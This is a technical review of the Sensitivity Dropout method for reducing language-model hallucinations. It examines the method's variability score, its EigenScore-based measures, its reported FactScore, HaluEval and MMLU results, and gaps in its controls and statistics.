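Ordinary pretraining changes its data less abruptly, but a milder version of the same process may cause models to lose and regain facts. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that a model becomes slightly more likely to state a fact each time the fact appears in the training data, then gradually loses that gain until the next appearance. Recall can also recover without another appearance. In a controlled experiment in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts collapsed during fine-tuning on new ones, recovered without any replay of the old facts, and then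 declined again more slowly. The recovery means the weights must have kept the facts while the model couldn't use them.

Changing the training data may help more than damping the changes in the network. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on one fact and then on ten others, and tested whether they could still use the first. When the later facts were repeated statements, accuracy on the first fact was 9.0% or 7.8%, depending on how the model had learned it. When they were varied examples, accuracy was 47.8% or 44.2%. Unlike a reduction in variance, accuracy measures whether the model's answers are right.

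### Averaging checkpoints and stopping early

Developers can make a model steadier with simpler methods than a new form of dropout. One is checkpoint averaging, which averages each weight across the last few saved copies of the model. If a weight has the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 at three checkpoints, the averaged model uses 0.3. The training doesn't change, and answering a question takes no more computation than before. The technique has long been common in machine translation, and according to *JaColBERTv2.5* (2024), Meta's final Llama 3.1 models are averages of their last few checkpoints. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting beyond Continual Learning* (2022) explains that averaging can fail if the checkpoints are too far apart, because their weights may no longer be comparable.

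Nishida and colleagues tested averages of 2 to 20 checkpoints, and also had the checkpoints vote on multiple-choice answers. Both methods made scores and individual answers steadier. The paper's mathematical argument for averaging predicts this steadiness, but no change in expected accuracy. If the checkpoints are close together, the score changes roughly in a straight line between them, so the averaged model should score about as well as its checkpoints do on average.

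In practice, average scores rose slightly. In one setting, the 13-billion-weight model's question-answering score rose from 0.579 to 0.592. This score measures how many characters an answer shares with the reference answer, so it doesn't separate wrong answers from partly right ones. The gains are still the most direct evidence that steadying a model might make it a little more accurate on facts. Voting steadied individual answers more than averaging did, but averaging raised the scores more.

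Voting can also make a model less accurate on facts that most checkpoints get wrong. If there is only one wrong alternative, a vote among five independent checkpoints is right 68% of the time when 60% of checkpoints get the fact right, but only 32% of the time when 40% do. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another, so voting may help more with confabulations than with a common misconception. A search found no study that applied checkpoint averaging or voting and then counted right, wrong and declined answers to factual questions.

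Early stopping means ending training when a score on held-out questions stops improving. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) provides evidence that it can preserve facts during continual training, the setting in which Mohammadzadeh and colleagues tested Sensitivity Dropout. The study trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on documents about particular entities for 100 passes. Perplexity fell and then levelled off. Factual recall peaked after three to five passes, then collapsed and fluctuated at a low level. Accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped sharply within the first five to ten passes and did not recover. A developer who tested recall would have stopped near its peak, but would have had no reason to stop if they had watched only perplexity. Few developers would make 100 passes over the same documents, but both declines began within the first ten.

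The questions used to choose a checkpoint can't also show how good it is. In the example with 100 facts, if the unstable ones switch independently, the best of 20 checkpoints will score about 74%. On 100 new facts of the same kind, its expected score is 70%, the same as the others.

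## How does Sensitivity Dropout work?

Like early stopping, Sensitivity Dropout compares checkpoints, but it uses the comparison to choose which coordinates to drop temporarily instead of which checkpoint to keep. It saves three checkpoints, ranks the coordinates by how much they changed, sets the top 20% to zero for the next three checkpoints, and then ranks them all again. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues believe that large changes in a coordinate are related to the swings in hallucination they saw in Pythia, and that dropping such coordinates will make the model more certain of its facts.

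### One vector for each text

The models in these experiments are transformers, in which each layer passes one vector per token to the next. The vectors have 2,048 coordinates in Pythia 1B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Sensitivity Dropout uses the vectors from the penultimate layer, because that layer is close to the output and so should be informative about how certain the model is.

To get a single vector for a whole text, the method averages the vectors of all its tokens, then averages the result with the vector of the last token:

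e = ½ × [(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)/m + hₘ]

Here h₁ to hₘ are the vectors of the m tokens, and e is the sentence embedding. If a text has three tokens and one coordinate of their vectors is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the embedding's value in that coordinate is 0.7. The last token gets extra weight, which makes some sense because only its vector can draw on the whole text.

An embedding index is one coordinate of the sentence embedding, and the sensitive embedding indices are those that change an unusual amount between checkpoints. An early version of the paper called the method Sensitive Neuron Dropout (SeND), and that acronym still appears in some captions of the January 2025 version and in the name of the code repository.

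The new name is more accurate. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. It combines its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to the result and contributes to many coordinates of the layer's output. An embedding index is one of those coordinates, and thousands of neurons can contribute to it, as can the attention layers. Zeroing an index therefore removes only a small part of what each of those neurons contributes, rather than the whole contribution of any one neuron. Evidence that particular neurons cause hallucinations isn't evidence that particular embedding indices do.

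### Ranking the coordinates

Before training starts, the method sets aside some of the data as tracking texts. The model doesn't train on these, but at each checkpoint the method records their sentence embeddings. The net change of a coordinate is the absolute difference between its values at two neighbouring checkpoints. Its variability score, V, multiplies the variance of its values by the sum of its net changes:

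V = Var(e) × Σ|e(t) − e(t − 1)|

The notation is somewhat ambiguous, so the examples below assume that the variance is taken across the three checkpoints, for one text at a time, and that the sum covers the two changes between them. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues' printed formula sums three changes for a window of three, which would require a fourth checkpoint, but their step-by-step algorithm sums only two.

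| Coordinate | Values at three checkpoints | Sum of changes | Variance | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.000067 | 0.000002 |
| Unstable | 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.054 |
| Steadily rising | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.036 |

The algorithm could also be read as computing V for each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and adding up the results. That would change the numbers but not the order of these three coordinates.

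The unstable coordinate moves 30 times as far as the stable one, but its score is 27,000 times as high. The variance grows with the square of the movement and the sum grows in proportion to it, so V grows with the cube.

The method will probably also drop a coordinate that rises steadily, as in the third row, even though it may be learning something useful. Its score is two-thirds that of the coordinate that jumps up and comes back down, and 18,000 times that of the stable one. This weakness arises because V measures movement of any kind, while Mohammadzadeh and colleagues are concerned with oscillation.

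V is also higher for coordinates with large values. If one coordinate is usually near 10 and another near 0.5, and both move by 5%, the first has a score 8,000 times as high. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penultimate layer of LLaMA-7B has many extreme values. One observation behind Sensitivity Dropout is that a few coordinates of Pythia's embeddings changed far more than the rest between training steps 125,000 and 143,000, whatever the text. Those coordinates may be unstable, or they may just have larger values. Dividing each change by the coordinate's typical size would help to separate the two explanations.

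The method next averages V over all the tracking texts and picks the top K per cent of coordinates. With K at 20, that is about 410 of the 2,048 coordinates in Pythia 1B. The cube also affects this ranking. Suppose a coordinate moves like the unstable one in the table on one text out of 100 and doesn't move on the others. Its average score is 0.00054, ten times that of a coordinate that makes the same movements at a tenth of the size on all 100 texts.

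### Dropping them

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues define the sensitive indices on the sentence embedding, but the model doesn't use that vector to predict anything. Sensitivity Dropout therefore presumably sets the same coordinates to zero in the individual tokens' vectors, because otherwise the dropping wouldn't affect training.

The last layer then has to predict the next token from the remaining 80% of the coordinates. The optimiser adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. While a coordinate of the penultimate layer's output stays at zero, that layer's output weights for it don't affect the loss, so the optimiser doesn't correct them. Dropping a coordinate therefore doesn't train it to be steadier. Any benefit has to come from the rest of the network learning to predict without it.

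Ordinary dropout works quite differently, even at the same rate:

| | Ordinary dropout | Sensitivity Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Which values go to zero | A random selection | Those with the highest V |
| How often the selection changes | Every training example | Every three checkpoints |
| Where it applies | Any layers the developer chooses | The penultimate layer |
| Scaling of the remaining values | Multiplied by 1/(1 − p) | Not specified |
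| After training | All values return | Not specified |

Sensitivity Dropout keeps a dropped coordinate off for three whole checkpoints. Under ordinary dropout with a rate of 20%, the chance that a given coordinate is off for even ten examples in a row is about one in ten million. This difference matters because Srivastava and colleagues' argument that dropout reduces co-adaptation depends on a new random draw for each example. Under a fixed mask, the remaining coordinates are always present together and can co-adapt as freely as the units of a slightly smaller network without dropout.

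Mohammadzadeh and colleagues give no scaling factor for the values that remain. Ordinary dropout scales them up to preserve their average over random masks, but that reason doesn't apply to a fixed mask. The model's normalisation will change the scale anyway. Llama models divide a vector by its root mean square before the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer use it. In the vector (3, 1, 1, 1, 1), this turns each 1 into 0.62. If the method zeroes the 3, each 1 becomes 1.12, which is 80% higher. Ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.2 would raise the remaining values by 25%.

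It's also unclear whether the last set of dropped coordinates stays at zero when the researchers test the model, which may affect its answers. If those coordinates come back, the last layer receives values that were missing from its most recent training. If they don't, the finished model has permanently lost a fifth of the affected layer's output, and anyone who uses it needs the list of dropped coordinates as well as the weights.

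Whether the mask is on while the method records the tracking texts also affects the next ranking. If it is on, the dropped coordinates are zero at all three checkpoints, so their scores are zero too. The method will therefore pick other coordinates next time, and no coordinate can be off for much more than half of the training. If the mask is off, the method could pick the same coordinates repeatedly.

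### EigenScore

To check whether dropping sensitive indices makes a model more certain, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues used EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues had devised for detecting hallucinations. EigenScore measures how much a model's internal representations differ across several answers to the same prompt.

The model first writes K answers, usually ten, at a temperature of 0.5. Each answer gives one embedding. A ten-by-ten covariance matrix, Σ, then records how each pair of embeddings varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix describe how much the embeddings spread out in each of ten independent directions. If the answers mean much the same, most of the eigenvalues are close to zero. If the answers differ, more of them are large. EigenScore is the average of their logarithms, after adding a small constant α to the diagonal of the matrix so that none of them is exactly zero:

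EigenScore = (1/K) × Σᵢ log λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI

Chen and colleagues set α to 0.001. If two answers both have the embedding (1, −1, 0, 0), the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. Adding α makes them 4.001 and 0.001, and the score is −2.76. If the second embedding is (0, 0, 1, −1) instead, both eigenvalues are 2 before α is added, and the score is 0.69. The scores can therefore be negative, although Mohammadzadeh and colleagues give their range as zero to infinity. With this α, the lowest possible score is about −6.9.

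As with SelfCheckGPT, ten identical wrong answers score as well as ten identical right ones. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by clipping the most extreme 0.2% of values at each end, which they thought were making the model overconfident. Clipping raised the AUROC of the detectors they tested by at most 1.8 percentage points.

EigenScore also turned out to be a weaker detector than it first appeared. Chen and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.83 for LLaMA-7B on four sets of questions. They counted an answer as correct if it shared enough wording with the reference answer or had a similar enough embedding. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested EigenScore on newer models and measured correctness in two ways. With word overlap, the average AUROC over three datasets was 0.763 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.817 for Mistral 7B. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the averages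 fell to 0.686 and 0.656. On 200 answers that people had also labelled, GPT-4o mini matched the human labels far more often than word overlap did. An AUROC of 0.656 means that a wrong answer has a higher EigenScore than a right one only about two times in three. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as some of the more elaborate detectors, so a change in the length of a model's answers might be mistaken for a change in how much it hallucinates.

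The score also depends on which embedding is used. Chen and colleagues used the last token's vector from the middle layer. In their tests on LLaMA-7B, layers near the middle worked clearly better than the final ones, and the last token worked better than an average over all tokens. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues use the penultimate layer and give half the weight to the average, which may make EigenScore a worse detector. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, averages the last layer's token vectors by default and takes logarithms to base 10. EigenScores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

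### The test that linked sensitive indices to EigenScore

Before using the method in training, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues tried dropping sensitive indices from finished Pythia checkpoints. The main test used Pythia 1B at training steps 133,000 to 143,000 and prompts from HELM, a dataset of Wikipedia-based passages that people have labelled as factual or hallucinated. They dropped the 10% of indices with the highest variability and compared this with dropping 10% at random, using 80 texts in each test. Dropping the sensitive indices lowered EigenScore more than random dropping did, in models of several sizes. The fall was larger for prompts that led to hallucinations than for those the model answered correctly.

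They took this as evidence that sensitive indices are important to the model's certainty. But zeroing coordinates can lower EigenScore even if the answers don't change. In the example with two different answers, setting the last two coordinates to zero lowers the score from 0.69 to −3.11 without changing either text. Dropping random coordinates has the same effect, which makes it a useful comparison, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because coordinates with large values tend to contribute more to the covariance, and V favours them. Prompts that lead to varied answers also start with more spread, so zeroing can remove more of it. A better test would be to generate new answers with the indices set to zero, then compare their meanings and count how many are true.

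The test also connects variation between checkpoints, which V measures, with variation between answers, which EigenScore measures. A coordinate may be important for one kind of variation but not the other.

### Efficient EigenScore and the stopping rule

Finding all the eigenvalues of a large matrix is slow, so Mohammadzadeh and colleagues developed an approximation, Efficient EigenScore (EES). The sum of the logarithms of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix's logarithm. EES estimates this trace without computing the individual eigenvalues.

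First, the method standardises the embeddings and divides them by their largest singular value, which brings all the eigenvalues between 0 and 1. It then replaces the logarithm with a weighted sum of Chebyshev polynomials. The first two are 1 and x, and each later one is 2x times the previous polynomial minus the one before that, so the third is 2x² − 1. The weights depend only on the logarithm, so they are the same for every matrix.

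Next, the method uses random vectors to estimate the trace of each polynomial of the matrix. If z is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then zᵀAz equals the trace of A on average. For a matrix with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the vector (1.2, −0.5) gives 2 × 1.44 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.63, and the average over many such vectors is 5. Each polynomial takes only a few more multiplications of a vector by the embedding matrix, so the method never builds the covariance matrix. EES is the weighted sum of these estimates, divided by K.

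The researchers describe EES as a separate measure, with values between −1 and 1, because the rescaling changes the eigenvalues. The change may be larger than that suggests, because the algorithm as written divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation across the ten answers, which removes information about the size of the differences. If every embedding moved to a hundredth of its former distance from the average, the answers would be much more alike, but EES would stay the same. The formula also divides by zero when a coordinate is zero in every answer. The code may handle both points differently. The researchers found that EES and EigenScore followed nearly identical curves in a training run of Pythia 1B on HELM.

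EES took about 4 minutes in that run and EigenScore about 8. In a separate timing test on a matrix with 100 million entries, they took about 4 and 7 seconds. It isn't obvious why computing the eigenvalues should take so long in practice. Ten embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B contain only 40,960 numbers, and their covariance matrix in Chen and colleagues' version is ten by ten, which a computer can decompose almost instantly. The time EES saves matters if the code instead uses a matrix with a row and a column for every embedding coordinate, as the researchers' complexity analysis seems to assume. Either way, the model still has to write ten answers to every prompt, which EES doesn't speed up.

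EES helps decide when training should end. It isn't part of the loss, and it doesn't affect the choice of coordinates, which depends on V alone. The algorithm sets one threshold for the loss and another for EES, and continues training while both are above their thresholds, so as written it would stop as soon as either fell below. That conflicts with the stated aim of a model whose loss has converged and whose facts are also stable, which would require training to continue while *either* is too high. In the experiments, the researchers trained until the loss converged.

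### Set-up and cost

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues continued training existing models (Pythia 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B) on one small dataset at a time, rather than pretraining any from scratch. The January 2025 version of their paper describes three datasets: HELM, MedHALT (questions in the style of medical entrance exams) and LegalBench (legal reasoning tasks). They used 200 items from each, and also trained on 2,000 from MedHALT. The final version, published at the ACL conference in July 2025, added CodeSearchNet, a set of programming prompts.

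In the final version, the researchers also froze three-quarters of each model's layers to reduce forgetting (24 layers in the 8B model and 12 in each of the two smaller ones). The ordinary training runs had the same layers frozen, which matters because freezing alone limits how far the coordinates can move between checkpoints. Those runs used no dropout of any kind, and the researchers compared sensitive indices with random ones only on finished checkpoints, so the training experiments can't separate the effect of choosing sensitive coordinates from the effect of dropping a fifth of them.

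They chose the settings by trying several values on Pythia 1B and comparing EES. They tried windows of one to four checkpoints, and three gave the fastest fall in EES on LegalBench. For K, they tried 10%, 20% and 30% and chose 20%. The main text gives 20% for all the experiments, but the appendix says the 8B model used 30% because a larger model needs more indices dropped. But a fixed percentage already drops more indices from a larger model. At 20%, the 8B model would lose about 819 indices, twice as many as Pythia 1B, and at 30% it loses about 1,229. They may have raised the rate because 20% had too little effect on EES, but they don't report a comparison for the 8B model.

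One pass over 2,000 HELM items with the 8B model took 61 minutes with Sensitivity Dropout and 55 minutes without, an increase of 11%. Most of the extra time goes to running the model on the tracking texts at each checkpoint, which the researchers compare to adding several validation steps. Ranking a few thousand coordinates takes very little time. The overhead would rise with more tracking texts or more frequent checkpoints, and fall if a developer kept the same tracking texts for a much longer training run.

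In the paper's formula, the compute needed to process the tracking texts grows with the square of the number of texts, which is an overestimate. Attention compares each token with others in the same text, so its compute grows with the square of a text's length, but doubling the number of texts should only about double the time.

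## What do the reported gains from Sensitivity Dropout show?

Compared with normal training, Sensitivity Dropout somewhat raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's claims that a reference source supports, but it took about 11% longer. The model got no better at recognising hallucinations, and it did far worse on a general exam after training on medical questions. The researchers claim in the published abstract that factual accuracy improved in four domains, but they checked the models' statements against a source in only one.

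### Results after training on Wikipedia text

Mohammadzadeh and colleagues used FactScore and HaluEval only on models they had trained on HELM, a Wikipedia-based dataset unrelated to the Stanford benchmark of the same name. Each cell in this table gives the result for normal training first, then the result for Sensitivity Dropout. "With retrieval" means the model also received documents in its prompt.

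| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.05 / 0.07 |
| FactScore with retrieval | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.25 / 0.28 |
| HaluEval accuracy | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.014 / 0.016 |
| HaluEval correctness | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.027 / 0.027 |
| HaluEval exact match | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.496 / 0.589 |
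| Token entropy (lower means more confident) | 0.95 / 0.79 | 1.01 / 1.01 | 1.49 / 1.44 |

The FactScore gains are the best evidence for Sensitivity Dropout. The score depends on what the models wrote rather than on their internal vectors, and it rose in all three models without retrieval. For the 8B model, the reference source supported 44 of every 100 claims instead of 39.

Chance could still explain much of this. Each figure is reported without its spread across training runs. A caption lists FactScore tests with 100 and with 1,000 data points, but it isn't clear which test produced these scores. Suppose the share of supported claims has a standard deviation of 0.25 from one text to the next. With 100 texts per model, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the choice of texts could easily produce a gain of 5 points. With 1,000 texts,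 the standard error is 1.1 points, and the same gain would be hard to attribute to the choice of texts.

The researchers also don't report how many claims each model made or how often it declined to answer. FactScore can rise when a model makes fewer claims, so the models trained with Sensitivity Dropout may have learned more facts, or they may just write shorter and safer answers.

The largest gain, from 0.40 to 0.50 with retrieval, depends on how strangely little retrieval helped the normally trained 8B model. Retrieval raised that model's score by only 0.01, but raised the normally trained Llama 1B's score by 0.10 and Pythia's by 0.20. If retrieval had helped the 8B model as much as it helped Llama 1B, normal training would have scored 0.49, and the advantage of Sensitivity Dropout would have been 0.01. The researchers also write that Sensitivity Dropout improved both 1B models with and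 without retrieval, but Llama 1B with retrieval scored 0.40 under both training methods.

The HaluEval results are flat for both Llama models. In every column, accuracy equals correctness times exact match, allowing for rounding. For the 8B model, 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735. This would follow if "correctness" were the share of replies that contain a usable yes or no, and "exact match" were the share of usable replies that are right. If so, Llama 1B's correctness of 0.99 shows only that it replied in the required format, and its accuracy of 0.49 is about what it would get by guessing. Pythia gave a usable reply to fewer than 3% of the questions, so the 9-point rise in its exact-match score amounts to two more right answers per thousand questions.

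Token entropy fell by 17% in the 8B model and by 3% in Pythia, but didn't change in Llama 1B. Llama 1B still gained as many FactScore points as the 8B model, so its gain didn't come from greater confidence about the next token.

### Where the headline percentages come from

The size of the claimed improvement differs between versions of the paper, and also between sections of the final one.

| Claim | Where it appears | Numbers that could produce it |
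|---|---|---|
| Reliability up by as much as 40% | Abstract of the 2024 version | Perhaps Pythia's FactScore: 0.02/0.05 = 40% |
| Reliability up by as much as 17% | Abstract of the 2025 version | Fall in the 8B model's token entropy: 0.16/0.95 = 16.8% |
| FactScore up by 11% | Results section, 2025 | 8B model without retrieval: 0.05/0.44 = 11.4% |
| FactScore up by 25% | Conclusion, 2025 | 8B model with retrieval: 0.10/0.40 = 25% |

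The results section of the final version describes the 17% as an increase in confidence at test time, which confirms that it comes from the entropy. A model that becomes more confident in a wrong date also has lower entropy, so the figure doesn't show that the model is right more often. Most readers would think it does, because the abstract calls it an improvement in "test-time reliability".

The 11% seems to come from dividing the gain by the new score. Dividing by the old score, as is usual, gives 12.8%. Rounding could also explain the 11%, since a rise from 0.393 to 0.436 would be 10.9%. The results section also gives a gain of 10% "relative to training with RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation). That might be the 10 percentage points between 0.40 and 0.50, or it might compare Sensitivity Dropout without retrieval (0.44) with normal training plus retrieval (0.40).

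In the abstract of the 2024 version, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues claimed an improvement of up to 40% without naming the measure. Pythia's FactScores in the final paper, printed as 0.05 and 0.07, give exactly that percentage, but this may be a coincidence. If they are the source, the 40% figure is imprecise, because rounding has a large effect on such low scores. The rise could be anywhere from 18% to 67%, and at best the model went from about 5 supported claims in 100 to about 7.

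### Medicine, law and code

According to the final abstract, the method improves factual accuracy in the "Wikipedia, Medical, Legal, and Coding domains". For medicine, law and code, the evidence consists of Efficient EigenScore (EES), token entropy and two general tests. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to run FactScore and HaluEval after training on the other datasets, and chose HELM because it resembles those tests. This similarity gives the method its best chance of showing a gain, but the results are little help in judging whether the gain carries over to other subjects.

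MedHALT's exam questions have known answers, so the researchers could have held some out of training and counted how many each model got right. This would have been easier than using FactScore, which needs a fact-checking system.

The final models trained with Sensitivity Dropout had a lower EES than the normally trained ones in every domain. The researchers call this a reduction, but their appendix says that in the 8B setting EES rose during training under both methods and ended lower with Sensitivity Dropout. By their own measure, at least some of this training left the model less certain than it was at the start, and Sensitivity Dropout limited the loss of certainty. The results tables omit the original models' scores, so both kinds of training may also have made the models less factual than they were before.

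The two general tests are HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short everyday description, and MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects. Each question in both tests has four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25. As before, the first number is for normal training.

| Training data | 8B, HellaSwag | 8B, MMLU | 8B, token entropy | Llama 1B, HellaSwag | Llama 1B, MMLU |
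|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.95 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.44 / 0.43 |
| MedHALT | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.43 / 0.40 |
| LegalBench | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.35 / 0.34 |
| CodeSearchNet | 0.40 / 0.69 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.42 |

The researchers conclude that the method doesn't harm performance on other tasks, and call the differences negligible and mostly within 2%. This is true of most of the table, where 12 of the 16 comparisons differ by no more than 2 points. But after medical training, the 8B model scored 0.42 on MMLU with Sensitivity Dropout and 0.64 without it. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a gap of 22 points. Some of those questions are about medicine, and scores by subject would show whether the model lost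 medical knowledge specifically.

After code training, the large difference instead favours Sensitivity Dropout, which scores 0.69 on HellaSwag against 0.40 for normal training. Anyone who concludes from this that the method preserved the model's common sense should also conclude that it caused the lower MMLU score after medical training.

A better explanation may be that the 8B runs were unstable. After medical training with Sensitivity Dropout, the 8B model scored barely higher on MMLU than the 1B model. After code training with either method, it scored much lower than the 1B model, at about the level of guessing. A learning rate that was too high could cause this. So could an unlucky run, and the researchers report only one figure for each setting. The higher dropping rate in the 8B model can't explain the near-guessing scores under normal training.

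These results also show that entropy is a poor measure of knowledge. The largest fall in entropy, 36%, came after code training, when the 8B model did no better than guessing on MMLU with either method. After medical training, its entropy was slightly lower with Sensitivity Dropout, but its MMLU score was much worse.

### Tuning and judging by the same score

Most of the evidence for Sensitivity Dropout is graphs in which EES is lower and steadier than with normal training. But Mohammadzadeh and colleagues chose the method's settings by their effect on EES, using LegalBench and HELM, two of the datasets on which they later compared final scores. The published stopping rule also depends on EES, although in the experiments they used the loss to decide when to stop training.

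Choosing the best of several settings makes a method look better than it is, because the best score is partly due to chance. If six settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be 1.27 standard deviations above a typical one. This effect is probably small here because the researchers averaged these trials over five or ten runs, which removes much of the chance variation.

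The more serious problem is that EES may fall without any change in truthfulness, and averaging doesn't fix that. A setting that only makes the embeddings of different answers more alike would then score as well as one that corrects false answers. The researchers could have tuned on EES and then judged the result by counting false statements, but they did this only after HELM training.

More uniform answers aren't reliably truer, especially in small models. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, tested models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights and found that their answers varied slightly less in meaning when they hallucinated than when they were right. The models tended to give the same common misconceptions when they were wrong, but framed correct answers in various ways. The benchmark's semantic-entropy scores were no use for detection until their direction was reversed.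 Two of the three models trained with Sensitivity Dropout are even smaller than the ones *HalluScan* tested.

*The Illusion of Progress* found a similar problem with eRank, another score based on eigenvalues. eRank divides each eigenvalue by their total, computes the entropy of the resulting shares and takes its exponential, which gives an effective number of directions in which the representations vary. Two equal eigenvalues give 2, and eigenvalues of 5 and 1 give about 1.6. The score looked promising when answers were graded by word overlap with a reference. Under measures closer to human judgement, it didn't consistently follow hallucination rates across datasets. eRank differs from EES, but both ignore the overall size of the spread and measure only its shape.

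### Deleting coordinates from fixed answers

The method drops coordinates from the same layer whose embeddings are used to compute the score. This biases the original EigenScore downward, because deleting embedding coordinates for a fixed set of answers can never raise the score.

*HIDE and Seek* (2025) gives the formula needed to prove this. Let Z be the d × N matrix whose columns are the embeddings of N answers. The covariance matrix is Σ = ZᵀCZ, where C subtracts the average of each embedding's coordinates from every coordinate in that embedding. As before, EigenScore is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of Σ + αI.

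Take any list of N weights, a, and let w = Za be the weighted sum of the embeddings. Then

aᵀΣa = Σₖ (wₖ − w̄)²

where the sum on the right runs over the coordinates of w, and w̄ is their average. Deleting coordinates removes some of these squared terms, none of which is negative. The average of the remaining coordinates may also change, but no other central value gives them a smaller sum of squares, so the change can only reduce the total further. The quantity aᵀΣa therefore can't rise, whatever the weights. By the min-max theorem, which defines each eigenvalue through the values of aᵀΣa for lists of weights with length 1, no eigenvalue can rise either when the eigenvalues are ranked by size. Their average logarithm can't rise, so neither can EigenScore.

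Here is an example with two answers, three coordinates and α = 0.001:

| | Embeddings | Eigenvalues before adding α | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) | 1 and 0.33 | −0.55 |
| First coordinate deleted | (1, 2) and (2, 1) | 1 and 0 | −3.45 |
| First coordinate set to zero | (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.55 |

Both answers have the same value in the first coordinate, so deleting it removes no difference between them. The score still drops sharply, as if the model had become much more certain, even though it would have written the same two texts.

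In the last row, setting a coordinate to zero raises the score. This isn't the same as deleting the coordinate, because the zero still counts towards the average that C subtracts. Without that subtraction, zeroing and deleting would be equivalent and neither could raise the score. They also give nearly the same result if an embedding's coordinates average close to zero both before and after the change.

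This matters most for the test with finished Pythia checkpoints, which used the original EigenScore. If the researchers deleted the indices and kept the same answers, the score could only fall or stay the same, whichever indices they chose, so only the comparison with random indices is informative.

The proof doesn't carry over to EES, because dividing the embeddings by their largest singular value also divides every eigenvalue by the largest one. Suppose two answers have the embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), leaving out the averaging step and α for simplicity. The eigenvalues are 5 and 1, with an average logarithm of 0.80. Deleting the first coordinate makes both eigenvalues 1 and lowers the average to 0. With rescaling, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2 before the deletion and 1 and 1 after it, so the average rises from −0.80 to 0. EES also standardises each coordinate separately, which changes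 the result again. Dropping coordinates can therefore raise or lower EES.

The lower EES curves may be partly an artefact, though they need not be. In the Pythia run where EES and EigenScore followed nearly the same curve, the bias in the original EigenScore applies if the dropped coordinates were off during the measurements. That bias wouldn't necessarily have lowered the curve, because the weights and the answers were changing too. The curves might also look steadier because the score left out the coordinates that had moved most. But if removing coordinates explained the whole effect, dropping 30% of the indices on Pythia would probably have reduced EES more than dropping 20%, and it didn't. The researchers could settle the matter by scoring every finished model with all its coordinates switched on.

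### The missing random control in training

The comparison with random indices on finished checkpoints shows that the choice of indices affects EigenScore, but not that choosing sensitive indices during training produces a better model, because the training experiments compared Sensitivity Dropout only with dropping nothing.

Two comparisons with random dropout would fill the gap. One would use ordinary dropout at the same rate in the same layer, with a new selection for every example. The other would choose indices at random and keep them off for three checkpoints, as Sensitivity Dropout does with the sensitive ones. If this second version raised FactScore just as much, the ranking would be unnecessary, and a developer could skip the tracking texts that account for most of the extra training time. If FactScore rose only when the sensitive indices were dropped, that would be evidence for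 the idea behind the method. Researchers would still need to test dropping the indices with the largest values, because the variability score favours those too.

Any fixed mask might help the model forget fewer of the facts it learned in pretraining. The weights behind the dropped coordinates receive no correction, so training on a small new dataset changes the model less. Lowering the learning rate or stopping training earlier could have the same effect without identifying sensitive indices.

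Mohammadzadeh and colleagues don't compare Sensitivity Dropout with other training methods because, they say, it is the first to address hallucinations during training. But earlier researchers had already trained models to make more accurate statements or to abstain, and ordinary dropout would have been a natural baseline even if nobody had ever used it against hallucinations. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues instead compare their method with retrieval. They concede that Sensitivity Dropout doesn't outperform methods applied after training, and recommend using it together with them. For the 1B models, retrieval after normal training scored higher than Sensitivity Dropout alone, with 0.40 against 0.35 for Llama and 0.25 against 0.07 for Pythia. For the 8B model, Sensitivity Dropout alone scored higher, because retrieval had so little effect after normal training.

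### Stated limits and later work

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only continual training, on small datasets and with models of up to 8 billion weights, because they lacked computing power. They say the method suits every stage of training and hope to see it tried in pretraining and on a Llama model with 405 billion weights. They expect it to help larger models more because they believe these models vary more during training.

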